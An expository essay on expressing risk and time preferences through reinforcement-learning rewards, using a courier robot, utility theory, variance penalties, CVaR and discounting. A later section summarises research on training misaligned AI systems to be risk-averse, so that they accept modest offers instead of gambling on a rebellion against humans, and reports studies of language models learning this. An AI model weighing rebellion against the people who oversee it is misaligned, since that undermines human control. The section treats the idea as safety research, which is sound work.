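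Suppose the designer's utility for a run is the square root of the gain in euros, leaving aside time and energy. The robot can take a job that pays 9 euros for sure, or one that pays 25 or nothing with equal chances. The gamble pays 12.5 euros on average, but its expected utility is 2.5, against 3 for the sure 9. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the designer considers just as good, is 6.25 euros, which also has a utility of 2.5.

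The square root is concave, so each extra euro adds less utility than the one before. Expected utility theory represents aversion to risk as concavity. Skalse and Abate give the example of people who would rather have 900,000 dollars for certain than an even chance of 2 million. One reason is that 2 million dollars is less than twice as good as 900,000.

If the designer found her curve by answering questions about gambles, it already contains her whole attitude to risk in gain, and an engineer who subtracts a further penalty for uncertainty counts that attitude twice. For example, she would prefer the gamble, with an expected utility of 2.5, to a sure 5.5 euros, with a utility of 2.35. If the engineer deducts a tenth of the standard deviation of utility, the gamble drops to 2.25 and the robot takes the 5.5 euros. The penalty would make more sense if her curve came only from choices between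 sure outcomes, since it would then contain no information about her attitude to risk. Even then, it would be better to ask her about gambles and redraw the curve, because penalties for spread cause other problems.

### Why a Markov reward can't be bent

An engineer might have a Markov reward that puts all histories in the right order but is too willing to gamble. The obvious remedy is a second Markov reward whose total is a concave function of the first one's total, such as its square root. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the total rewards from two Markov rewards with the same discount factor $\gamma \geq 0.5$. If they put all infinite histories in the same order, then

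$$G_1(\xi) = b\,G_2(\xi) + a, \qquad b > 0,$$

for every history $\xi$. The two rewards then also agree about every lottery.

We can rescale both rewards so that each gives 0 to the worst transition and 1 to the best. (These transitions are the same under both rewards, because both give the same ranking of histories that repeat one transition for ever.) Any other transition has some reward $x$ under the first reward, so a history that starts with it and then repeats the worst transition for ever has a total of $x$. When $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, some sequence of only best and worst transitions also has a total of exactly $x$, much as any fraction can be written in binary. The two histories tie under the first reward, so they must tie under the second. The second reward also gives the best-and-worst sequence a total of $x$, so it must give $x$ to the other transition too. The two rescaled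 rewards are therefore identical.

Skalse and Abate say it isn't clear whether the theorem needs $\gamma \geq 0.5$, but it does need some lower limit. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. Changing the 0.5 to 0.6 leaves all histories in the same order, because the first step at which two histories differ still outweighs everything after it. But the new totals aren't a rescaling of the old ones. This hardly matters in practice, because discount factors are typically 0.9 or more.

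The theorem rules out all the standard risk-averse utilities of total reward: exponential, quadratic, logarithmic and isoelastic (a family based on powers, which includes the square root). But it covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, and a particular town allows only some of them. If the town is shaped like a tree, so that each state can be reached by only one route, the total of a second Markov reward can equal any function of the first one's total. Skalse and Abate think this exception matters little, because the designer would need to know the town in detail and the reward would fail elsewhere. The exception does suggest a remedy, though, because in a tree the state reveals everything that has happened so far.

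### The same offer on a good day

Suppose the robot has already earned 144 euros when it gets the choice between 9 euros and the coin flip. The sure job would bring the total to 153 euros, with a utility of 12.37. The coin flip would bring it to 169 or 144 euros, with utilities of 13 and 12, so its expected utility is 12.5 and the designer now prefers it. She switches as soon as the robot has earned about 2.16 euros.

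If the state consists of location, battery charge and parcel, the robot can be in the same state with 0 euros or with 144. A Markov reward gives each job's outcomes the same values at both balances, so it can't favour the sure job at one balance and the gamble at the other. To fix this, the designer can add the balance to the state and set the reward equal to the change in the square root of the balance. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, as they do whenever the reward is the change in utility.

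| Balance before the offer | Reward for earning 9 | Reward for earning 25 | Expected reward from the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 144 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.5 |

The robot simply maximises its expected total reward, without any special algorithm for risk, and makes the designer's choice in both cases.

An exponential utility, $u(g) = 1 - e^{-\alpha g}$, doesn't need the balance. Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that measures how averse to risk the designer is. Money already earned multiplies the differences between future utilities by a common factor, so it never changes which gamble is better. With $\alpha = 0.1$, she prefers the sure 9 euros to the coin flip at every balance. If a transition $t$ earns $g$ euros and the history $h$ follows, then

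$$u(t\cdot h) = (1 - e^{-\alpha g}) + e^{-\alpha g}\,u(h).$$

This is the recursion in the Markov reward theorem of Bowling and colleagues, with a reward of $1 - e^{-\alpha g}$ and a discount of $e^{-\alpha g}$. If no transition loses money, the discount stays between 0 and 1, so a Markov reward can express this kind of risk aversion. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which requires both rewards to use the same fixed discount factor.

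### Planning with a running total

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop a general method for agents that keep a running total, which they call "stock". Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced the idea in 2011 for one particular measure of risk. If $c_t$ is the stock at step $t$ and $r_{t+1}$ is the next reward, the new stock is

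$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps past and future rewards in the same units. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that starts with nothing and earns 9 on its first step has a stock of 10, because a reward of 9 on the first step counts as much as a reward of 10 on the second.

The method tracks the whole probability distribution of total reward, instead of only its average, and chooses actions by their effect on the distribution of stock plus future reward. Suitable objectives include finishing as close as possible to a target and maximising the chance of passing a threshold. The designer can also set the initial stock. For example, a robot that starts at −100 with a target of 0 has to earn 100 to reach it. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play the video game Pong to different scores, using the initial stock to set the target score.

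Their guarantees depend on the utility function. If runs have a maximum length and there is no discounting, the method can optimise the expected value of any function of the final stock. With discounting, rescaling all outcomes by $\gamma$ must not change the designer's preferences. The square root meets this condition, because $\sqrt{\gamma c} = \sqrt{\gamma}\sqrt{c}$, but the exponential does not. If runs have no maximum length, the guarantees also require that the function is nowhere infinitely steep. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so they do not cover it in this case, although Ávila Pires and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary.

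### Penalising variance

So far we have assumed that a utility function describes the designer's aversion to risk. Many engineers instead score a policy by its mean gain minus a penalty for variance, which is the average squared distance of the gain from its mean. With a penalty of 1 per unit of variance, a certain gain of 4 euros scores 4 and a certain gain of 0 scores 0. A coin flip between them has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2.

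A designer who uses this score prefers 4 euros to nothing, but prefers nothing to a coin flip between 4 euros and nothing. The second preference looks like a mistake, since she can't lose money on the flip. It also violates the independence axiom, which requires a coin flip between 4 and 0 euros to be at least as good as one between 0 and 0. Under any utility function, the flip's expected utility is halfway between the utilities of 4 euros and nothing, so no reward can reproduce this ranking, even if it depends on the full history.

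Bowling and colleagues are more hopeful about variance penalties, which they discuss as a challenge to the reward hypothesis. In their example, an agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A policy that ignores the first reward cannot do this. They say that the example violates only their axiom about time, temporal γ-indifference, and that enlarging the state solves the problem.

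This is right about the best policy but not about the ranking of the others. Let the penalty be 3 per unit of variance, and compare three policies:

- The agent chooses the opposite of the first reward. The total is always 1, and the score is 1.
- The agent always takes the further 1. The total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, and the score is 0.75.
- Before each run, the agent picks one of these two policies at random, with a two-thirds chance of the one that always takes the further 1. The average is 1.33, the variance is 0.22, and the score is 0.67.

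The random policy scores lower than both of the policies it mixes. Under any utility function, its value would lie between theirs, so the example also violates independence, and enlarging the state cannot fix that.

The best policy survives because of a property of variance. If $X$ is the total and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(X) = \max_b\, \mathbb{E}\left[X - \lambda (X-b)^2\right].$$

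For any fixed $b$, the right-hand side is an ordinary expected utility that rewards large totals and penalizes distance from $b$. If the designer sets $b$ to the average total of the best policy, a reward built from this utility will lead the agent to a policy with the highest possible score. In the example, $b$ is 1, and totals of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of −3, 1 and −1. However, the right $b$ depends on which policies are available, so a reward tuned for one town may be wrong for another.

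### Caring about the worst cases

Conditional value at risk is a more sensible measure than a variance penalty. At the 50 per cent level, it is the average outcome in the worst half of cases, and at the 5 per cent level, in the worst twentieth. It never ranks a coin flip between 4 euros and nothing below a guarantee of nothing, as a variance penalty can.

Scoring a plan by the average of its worst half of outcomes still violates independence. A sure 4 euros scores 4 and a coin flip between 0 and 10 euros scores 0, so the designer prefers the sure 4. Now suppose there is an even chance that a special order will replace either job and pay 20 euros. The sure job still scores 4, but the gamble now scores 5, the average of 0 and 10, so the designer switches to the gamble. The special order is equally likely and pays the same under either plan, but it moves the gamble's 10-euro result into the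 worst half, so that result now counts towards the score.

Agents can nevertheless be good at maximising this measure from a given starting point. At level $\tau$, it equals

$$\max_b \left\{ b + \tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[\min(X-b,\,0)] \right\},$$

which again is an expected utility once $b$ is fixed. Ávila Pires and colleagues handle it by choosing a suitable initial stock. As with variance, the choice of $b$ depends on the policies available, so this finds the best policy without giving a reward that ranks all lotteries as the designer does.

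Researchers already train language models for chosen levels of conditional value at risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that takes the desired level of risk as an input, so users can change the level without training a separate model for each one. The models in the experiments ranged in size from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Is it irrational to violate independence?

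A variance penalty is easy to dismiss, but the choices that Allais described have serious defenders. No bend in the utility curve can account for them. If $u(0) = 0$ and we leave out the 89 per cent chance that the options share, preferring the certain 1 million dollars requires

$$0.11\,u(1\text{ million}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{ million}),$$

and preferring a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million requires the reverse.

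The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that such choices can be rational. In her theory, a person has utilities, probabilities and a separate attitude to risk, represented by a function $r$. To value a lottery, the person starts with the utility of its worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement in utility multiplied by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the chance of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its size, so the person gives more weight to bad outcomes.

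Suppose 0, 1 million and 5 million dollars have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and $r(p) = p^2$. The certain million is worth 1. The lottery, with a 99 per cent chance of at least 1 million and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, is worth $0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.10^2 \times 1 = 0.990$, so she takes the million. In the other problem, the 10 per cent chance of 5 million is worth 0.020 and the 11 per cent chance of 1 million is worth 0.012, so she takes the chance of 5 million, and her two choices fit Allais's pattern.

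Defenders of independence argue that she will want to reverse one of her choices if she learns more. Suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides each problem, and the options differ on only 11 of them. After choosing, she hears that the winning ticket is one of the 11. In both problems, she is now choosing between 1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million. If she prefers the million, she wants to reverse her choice of the 10 per cent chance, and if she prefers the gamble, she wants to give up the certain million. With the numbers above, the gamble is now worth 1.65, so she would pay to swap her million for it. The options pay the same on the other 89 tickets, so swapping leaves her with the lottery she turned down, minus the fee.

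Buchak answers that a person has to choose a gamble as a whole, before she knows which ticket will win. She can reasonably care about features of the whole gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is, even though only one outcome will happen. Utilities and probabilities alone don't determine how much weight a good minimum should get against a chance of something better. On this view, she can also foresee that she'll want to swap, and plan for it, for example by refusing to hear about the draw.

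That seems a respectable position for a person, but it's awkward for a designer. A robot gets new information at every step, so it would constantly face situations where abandoning its plan looks better, and a method that chooses each action by looking only at what can still happen would abandon it. The designer could keep independence by treating "ended up with nothing after turning down a certain million" as a worse outcome than "ended up with nothing", and a history-dependent reward could then reflect the difference. But if she means that the gamble itself is worse, rather than that the robot's owner will feel regret, no reward will express her view.

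### Training AI systems to be risk-averse

In the cases above, the designer wants the agent to share her attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes giving AI systems an attitude to risk that humans would find strange. The paper is about misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Suppose such a system thinks a rebellion against humans has a 50 per cent chance of success. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it cooperative.

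The proposal is to train systems towards the exponential utility $u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$, where $w$ is the system's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ is, for example, 0.01. This utility never exceeds 1, however great the wealth. Even if the system gives people only a 51 per cent chance of keeping their promise, an offer of about 394 dollars is enough to bring the expected utility, $0.51 \times (1 - e^{-3.94})$, slightly above 0.5. With a much larger $\alpha$, the system might prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing 10 dollars to a 51 per cent chance of earning 394.

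The exponential form has the advantage that a system's wealth doesn't affect its choices. The system therefore doesn't take more risk as it gets richer, and a trainer can tell whether a choice was correct without knowing what the system owns or expects to own. Forethought also prefers this form to theories like Buchak's because it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the usual money pumps don't give a sophisticated system a reason to abandon it.

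One suggested training method pays the system real money according to its reward. Instead of starting with money and working out a reward, as in the courier's case, the trainer keeps the existing reward and works out the money. If $A_{t-1}$ is what the system has so far, its reward is $r_t$ and there is no discounting, the payment is

$$P_t = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{1 - \beta\, r_t\, e^{\alpha A_{t-1}}}.$$

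This formula makes utility rise by $\beta r_t$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant that the trainer chooses. Expected utility is then a linear function of expected total reward, so ranking policies by either gives the same order. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a system that starts with no money and repeatedly gets a reward of 1 earns 10.54 dollars for the first reward and 69.31 dollars for the ninth. The tenth payment would be infinite, so the trainer has to cap the rewards and choose a small enough $\beta$.

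Mathematically, a system with the desired utility for money would do as well as possible in training, but so would one that ignored the money and cared only about the reward, because the method makes the two goals coincide. Training would penalise a system that valued every extra dollar equally, since it would gamble for the large later payments, but good performance can't show that a system has any particular attitude to money. If total reward can take only two values, the method also has no effect on attitudes to risk, because every system that wants more money then maximises the chance of the higher value. Forethought notes that most pass-or-fail training setups include length penalties or similar adjustments, which give total reward more than two values. For tasks that really have only two, it suggests letting the system bet on its own success.

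### Does it carry over to high stakes?

Developers can't test a system with the whole world really at stake, so risk aversion learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, a 2026 study by Kristina Zhang and colleagues, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. Before training, the model chose the safe "Cooperate" option in 2.45 per cent of cases. After training on low-stakes choices, it chose the safe option at astronomically high stakes in about 65 per cent of cases when it learned from worked examples, 67 per cent when some of those examples were exact ties, and 46 per cent when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The stakes spanned 98 orders of magnitude. The risk aversion also carried over in part from the model's own money to computing time, lives saved and a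 user's money.

These are large effects, but a third or more of the answers were still wrong, and the choices were hypothetical. A correct answer also doesn't always require the intended utility function. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a test item in which the model has 70,000 dollars. It chooses between an 86 per cent chance of gaining 28,000 and a 78 per cent chance of gaining 890,000, and it loses everything otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.01$, losing everything is so bad that only its probability matters, so the first option is correct even though its expected gain is about 665,000 dollars lower. A model that always picked the option less likely to end in ruin would get this right without calculating any utilities.

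Dhoot and colleagues trained four newer models on a written description of a risk-averse character, then changed the format of the tests, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer task or replacing numbers with words like "likely". On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions answered correctly in 90 and 95 per cent of cases, against 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained with the earlier study's methods. On the two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. After character training, the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble designed to be close to the point of indifference, which suggests that it had learned to avoid risk rather than to weigh it. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards.

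Models without such training have attitudes to risk too. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4 per cent of risk neutrality at every scale tested. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 per cent of a gamble's average value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes and roughly 15 per cent at 10 million dollars. Forethought's target is still far more risk-averse. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a coin flip between nothing and 20 million dollars is worth about 69 dollars. The change with scale also matters to an ordinary designer, who might try out a model with a small sum and then entrust it with a large one, because the model could pass the small test and then be more cautious than she wants with the rest of her money.

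### Tasks about what remains possible

Some cautious instructions concern what an agent is able to do, rather than gambles over outcomes. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The courier can obey this without going back to its depot, as long as it avoids places from which it couldn't go back.

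Suppose the robot drives down a hill, delivers a parcel at the bottom and ends its run there. In one town it could have driven back up, but in another the road is too steep to climb. The robot's history can be identical in both towns, yet it obeyed the instruction only in the first. A reward for the instruction therefore has to depend on how the environment works as well as on what happened. Even a utility function over whole histories must give both runs the same value, unless the histories include something like a map or a sign at the top of the hill.

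Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as a given modal task does. For instance, the designer could work out which places in town have no way back and penalise the robot for entering them. But no single ordinary reward works in every environment unless the task's dependence on the environment makes no difference to the ranking. Skalse and Abate consider environment-specific rewards unsatisfactory because the designer would have to know each town in detail, and much of the point of reinforcement learning is to let agents work in unmapped environments.

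A designer who wants the robot back only because a stranded robot is expensive may not need a modal task. She can penalise being stranded instead. If the robot's model of the town includes breakdowns and sudden calls to return, the robot will avoid the steep hill whenever the risk outweighs the fee. This depends on the model being accurate. Skalse and Abate point out that a robot trained in an imperfect simulation may underestimate real-world dangers, and that an instruction to avoid risky places, rather than only unsafe ones, would give it some margin for error.

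## Can one reward express preferences about time?

A designer who says that time matters could mean that each minute on the road costs her money, that she wants her money soon, or that something may stop the robot before it finishes. Engineers usually code the running cost as a penalty per step, the impatience as a discount factor, and the risk of interruption as a probability that the run ends. All three make a slow delivery worth less than a quick one, so it's easy to use one in place of another, but they can lead the robot to make different choices.

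### A charge, a discount and a chance of stopping

Suppose the courier robot can take a job that pays 36 euros after 10 minutes or one that pays 40 euros after 30 minutes. With a charge of 0.1 per minute, the jobs are worth 35 and 37, so the robot takes the longer one. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, they are worth 32.6 and 29.6, so it takes the shorter one. The charge takes the same amount off every job of a given length, while the discount takes a proportion of the fee, so the charge takes more off small fees. A job that pays 2 euros after 30 minutes is worth −1 with the charge and about 1.5 with the discount, so only the charge makes the robot refuse it.

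Unlike a charge per minute, discounting also gives the robot a reason to put off costs. If it has to spend 5 euros on a new tyre at some point, waiting 100 minutes cuts the discounted cost to 1.83 euros.

Discounting can have exactly the same effect as a constant chance of stopping. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes a run that an outside event ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, after which the agent earns nothing. The agent then has a chance of $\gamma^t$ of collecting a reward that is $t$ steps away, so its expected total without discounting is the same as if the run had no such chance of ending and rewards were discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. If the robot has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each minute, it has a 74 per cent chance of collecting the 40 euros, so the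 reward is worth 29.6 euros on average.

Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant discount may be inaccurate if the chance of stopping depends on what the agent does. Suppose a robot earns a fee of 8 euros for completing a trip. A frozen canal takes 10 minutes, with a 5 per cent chance of sinking each minute, and a road takes 20 minutes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a breakdown each minute. The expected fee is 4.79 euros by canal and 7.84 by road. A robot with a constant discount of 0.99 per minute and no other model of the danger values them at 7.24 and 6.54, so it takes the canal. The discount also leaves out the cost of losing the robot if it sinks.

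The match also holds only for averages. If the designer's utility is the square root of the gain, a 74 per cent chance of 8 euros has an expected utility of 2.09, while a certain 5.92 euros has a utility of 2.43. She therefore can't replace the risk of a breakdown with a smaller certain fee.

Many engineers discount simply to make training easier. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) note in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that discounting reduces the errors and variance that distant rewards cause in training. This is harmless if the discount factor is high enough. Dewanto and Gallagher cite David Blackwell's result that, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. In the choice between 36 and 40 euros, the discount factor must be above about 0.995. But Moghimi and colleagues add that discount factors near 1 can make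 training slow and unstable, so the engineer may have to choose between a lower factor that makes training easier and a higher one that preserves the intended problem.

Small changes in the discount factor matter more than they seem to. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a constant income that lasts for ever, whose value rises by over 10 per cent when the discount factor goes from 0.990 to 0.991. The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a step. If an engineer shortens the courier's steps from a minute to ten seconds and keeps the factor at 0.99, the value of an 8-euro fee half an hour away falls from 5.9 to 1.3 euros, even though the designer is as patient as before.

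### What a constant discount factor assumes

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the modern form of discounted utility in 1937. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that he was mainly looking for a way to measure utility and needed choices over time as a step towards it. In his model, a person with an income of $x$ at each moment maximises

$$\int_0^b U(x)\,e^{-\pi t}\,dt,$$

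where $\pi$ is the rate at which later utility loses weight. If time moves in steps, $e^{-\pi}$ is the discount factor. Samuelson assumed a constant rate for simplicity and called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such an integral. According to Becker and Boyd, economists nevertheless came to rely on sums of this kind because they simplify the mathematics, and pushed the question of plausibility aside.

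The integral assumes that what happens at one moment doesn't change the value of what happens at another. Fievet's counterexample is a diner whose enjoyment of the first course depends on whether there will be a second. A constant discount rate also makes the designer's preferences stationary, meaning that only the gap between dates matters. If she is indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 in a year, she must also be indifferent between 1,000 euros in five years and 1,100 in six. She therefore has no reason to revise her plan as the dates approach.

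*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) derives impatience from simple conditions on how someone ranks endless programmes of consumption. One condition, non-complementarity, is that the ranking of what happens first doesn't depend on what follows, or the reverse. Another, stationarity, is that if two programmes start the same way, dropping the shared start and bringing everything else forward leaves their order unchanged. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives both in symbols. Koopmans also required a best and a worst programme. Roughly, this means that an improvement can't count just as much at every later date, because endless improvements would then add up without limit.

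Choices between single dated payments alone don't determine a discount factor. Suppose the designer is indifferent between 8 euros now and 10 euros in 20 minutes. Her discount factor is about 0.989 per minute if her utility equals the gain, but about 0.994 if it is the square root of the gain. Fievet describes a 1982 theorem by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein showing that, in general, many pairs of a utility function and a discount rate fit the same choices. Asking the designer about lotteries can resolve the ambiguity, because her answers determine the utility curve.

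### A discount that varies from step to step

Suppose each of the courier's steps takes it from one junction to the next. Most steps are streets that take a minute, but one is a ferry that takes an hour. If the designer discounts at 0.99 per minute, she should multiply the rewards that follow a street by 0.99 and the rewards that follow the ferry by $0.99^{60}$, or about 0.55. A constant discount per step can't do this because it applies the same factor to both.

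A penalty for boarding would not fix this, because it subtracts the same amount from every job's value, while an hour's delay reduces each value by the same proportion. If the best job on the far side pays 10 euros on arrival, the ferry trip should be worth 5.47. With a discount of 0.99, it is worth 9.9 before the penalty, so a penalty of 4.43 gives the right value. But with the same penalty, a trip to a 4-euro job is worth −0.47 instead of 2.19. The robot would then rank that trip below a near-side job that pays 1 euro, although the designer prefers the trip.

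In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Silviu Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. The paths have utilities of 100, 0 and 50, respectively. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to plans that switch between paths. No reward function with a constant discount below 1 matches all these utilities. The rewards that fit the agent's best choices put two of the other plans in the wrong order.

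Pitis argues that such preferences are rational because they satisfy seven axioms. Besides von Neumann and Morgenstern's four and one about actions that never occur, there is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank plans for the future the same way before and after its next action. The last axiom, horizon continuity, requires that following a plan for $n$ steps and then switching gets as close as we like to never switching, as $n$ grows. These axioms imply

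$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[U(s',\Pi)],$$

where the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, reaches state $s'$ and then follows plan $\Pi$. The discount $\Gamma$ can depend on the state and the action, as the ferry requires.

Pitis also proves that, for any constant discount below 1, some reward gives the best policy its correct utility in every state. The ferry penalty of 4.43 comes from the same formula and has the weakness Pitis identifies. It can rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, which matters whenever training stops short of the best policy.

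Unlike the discount in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, $\Gamma$ can exceed 1. Earlier economists ruled this out by imagining an agent that repeats the same step before some fixed future. If the step's discount is above 1, the future's value grows without limit as the repetitions increase. Pitis replies that many such sequences are impossible, just as a chess player can't keep repeating the same opening pawn move, so they don't need a utility. The reply seems right for any step the robot can't immediately repeat, provided that other steps eventually bring the product of the discounts down.

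The argument shows that a variable discount is necessary only if the state and the reward stay unchanged. The courier's designer could keep the discount at 0.99 per step, add the extra minutes spent on ferries to the state, and multiply later rewards by 0.99 for each extra minute. Pitis also concedes that people have no obvious way to express preferences over the abstract futures that the axioms concern.

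### Attributes with different discount factors

Skalse and Abate's theorem about weighted sums assumes that every attribute has the same discount factor. Suppose instead that the designer values a unit of energy saved at 1, with a discount factor of 0.5 per step, and a unit of gain at 0.8, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step.

| Steps away | Energy saved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
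| 3 | 0.125 | 0.583 |

When the robot is three steps from a junction where it can either save a unit of energy or earn a unit of gain, it plans to take the gain. When it arrives, both options are immediate, and it saves energy instead, even though it has learned nothing new on the way.

When the choice recurs, an agent can lose much of the available value. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever is worth 3.00, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays now and plans to start work at the next step. But it faces the same choice at every step, so it keeps playing and ends up with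 the plan worth 1.00.

Pitis proves that no Markov reward can avoid this in general. The combined preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and dynamic consistency, and they must be indifferent between two plans whenever every separate objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the separate values, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Take two plans for what happens after the next step, and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences between them on the two objectives. Viewed from one step earlier, the combined difference is $w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2$. If the combination has a discount $\gamma$ of its own, then

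$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2 = \gamma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2).$$

With enough different plans, this can hold for all of them only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \gamma$ or a weight is zero.

Letting the weights depend on the history solves this problem. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by the ratio of that objective's discount to the combined discount. If the courier's combined discount is 0.9, the weight on gain stays the same and the weight on energy falls to 5/9 of its previous value at each step. At the junction, saving energy is worth 0.17 and the gain 0.8, so the robot keeps to its plan. The reward now depends on when the plan began, but tracking this takes only one extra number per objective. If the discounts are constant, a count of steps is enough.

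But the designer may not want a robot that keeps to its plan forever. After 20 steps, the weight on energy is less than a hundred-thousandth of what it was, and the robot will waste energy for almost any gain. Pitis acknowledges this problem, which arises because dynamic consistency lets the initial preferences determine everything that follows. One proposed compromise is to reset the weights every $N$ steps. The courier's designer could do this each morning, so that each day has a separate plan.

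Another compromise lets the old weights fade gradually. Pitis tests it on a version of the work-and-play problem in which the agent's preference shifts over ten steps from constant play to occasional play. Judged by its preferences at the first step, an agent that ignores its earlier preferences scores 2.635, while one whose old weights fade slowly scores 3.198, close to the maximum of 3.200. The second agent still ends up playing every ten steps, as its later preferences favour.

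Before accepting two discount factors, a designer should check whether both describe impatience. If she cares about energy mainly because electricity is expensive this afternoon, the robot needs the electricity price in its state, not a separate discount for energy. Two discount factors are harder to avoid when a robot serves several people. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves a married couple, who need not be equally patient.

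### Separating risk from uneven timing

Suppose the designer rewards the robot with the square root of each day's gain and ignores discounting. A coin flip between 0 and 16 euros on one day is then as good as a certain 4 euros, and 16 euros one day and nothing the next is as good as 4 euros on both days. In each case she gives up half the average gain to avoid variation. A discounted sum of fixed rewards ties these two preferences together, because the same curve determines her attitude to variation across days and across possible outcomes. But she might not mind uneven days as long as the month's total is predictable.

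Economists separate the two with a kind of recursive utility that David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced in 1978. A popular special case, according to *Dynamic Programming* (2024), is due to Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin. Their formula, which *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) gives in a single line, has two parts. The person first replaces the uncertain value of the next period, $V_{t+1}$, with the certain value that she considers just as good:

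$$M_t = \left(\mathbb{E}_t[V_{t+1}^{\,s}]\right)^{1/s}.$$

She then combines this with what she consumes now, $g_t$:

$$V_t^{\,r} = (1-\beta)\,g_t^{\,r} + \beta\,M_t^{\,r}.$$

In the courier's case, $g_t$ is the day's gain, and $\beta$ is a discount factor. The designer doesn't mind uneven timing if $r = 1$ and minds it more as $r$ falls. Likewise, she is neutral about risk if $s = 1$ and more averse as $s$ falls. If $r = s$, putting the first equation into the second gives

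$$V_t^{\,r} = (1-\beta)\,g_t^{\,r} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_t[V_{t+1}^{\,r}],$$

which is an ordinary discounted sum.

The separation makes the designer care about when she gets news. Let $r = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The robot will earn 8 euros on Monday and, with equal chances, 16 or nothing on Tuesday. Tuesday is the last day, and its value is its gain. If nobody knows the result until Tuesday, Tuesday's gamble is worth 4 on Monday, and the whole plan is worth $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 4 = 6$. If the result is known on Monday morning, the plan is worth either 12 or 4 at that point, and on Sunday the designer values that prospect the same as a certain 7.46. She would therefore pay to learn the result early, even though she can do nothing with the news.

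No reward, even one that depends on the whole history, can reproduce these preferences, because they violate independence. A plan that earns 12 euros on Monday and nothing on Tuesday is also worth 6, so it ties with the Tuesday gamble. Suppose each plan now has a one-half chance of being replaced by 8 euros on Monday and nothing on Tuesday. The gamble becomes 8 euros on Monday and a one-in-four chance of 16 on Tuesday, which is worth 4.5. The other plan becomes an even chance of a plan worth 6 or one worth 4, and Monday's earnings will reveal which. This mixture is worth 4.95, so the two no longer tie.

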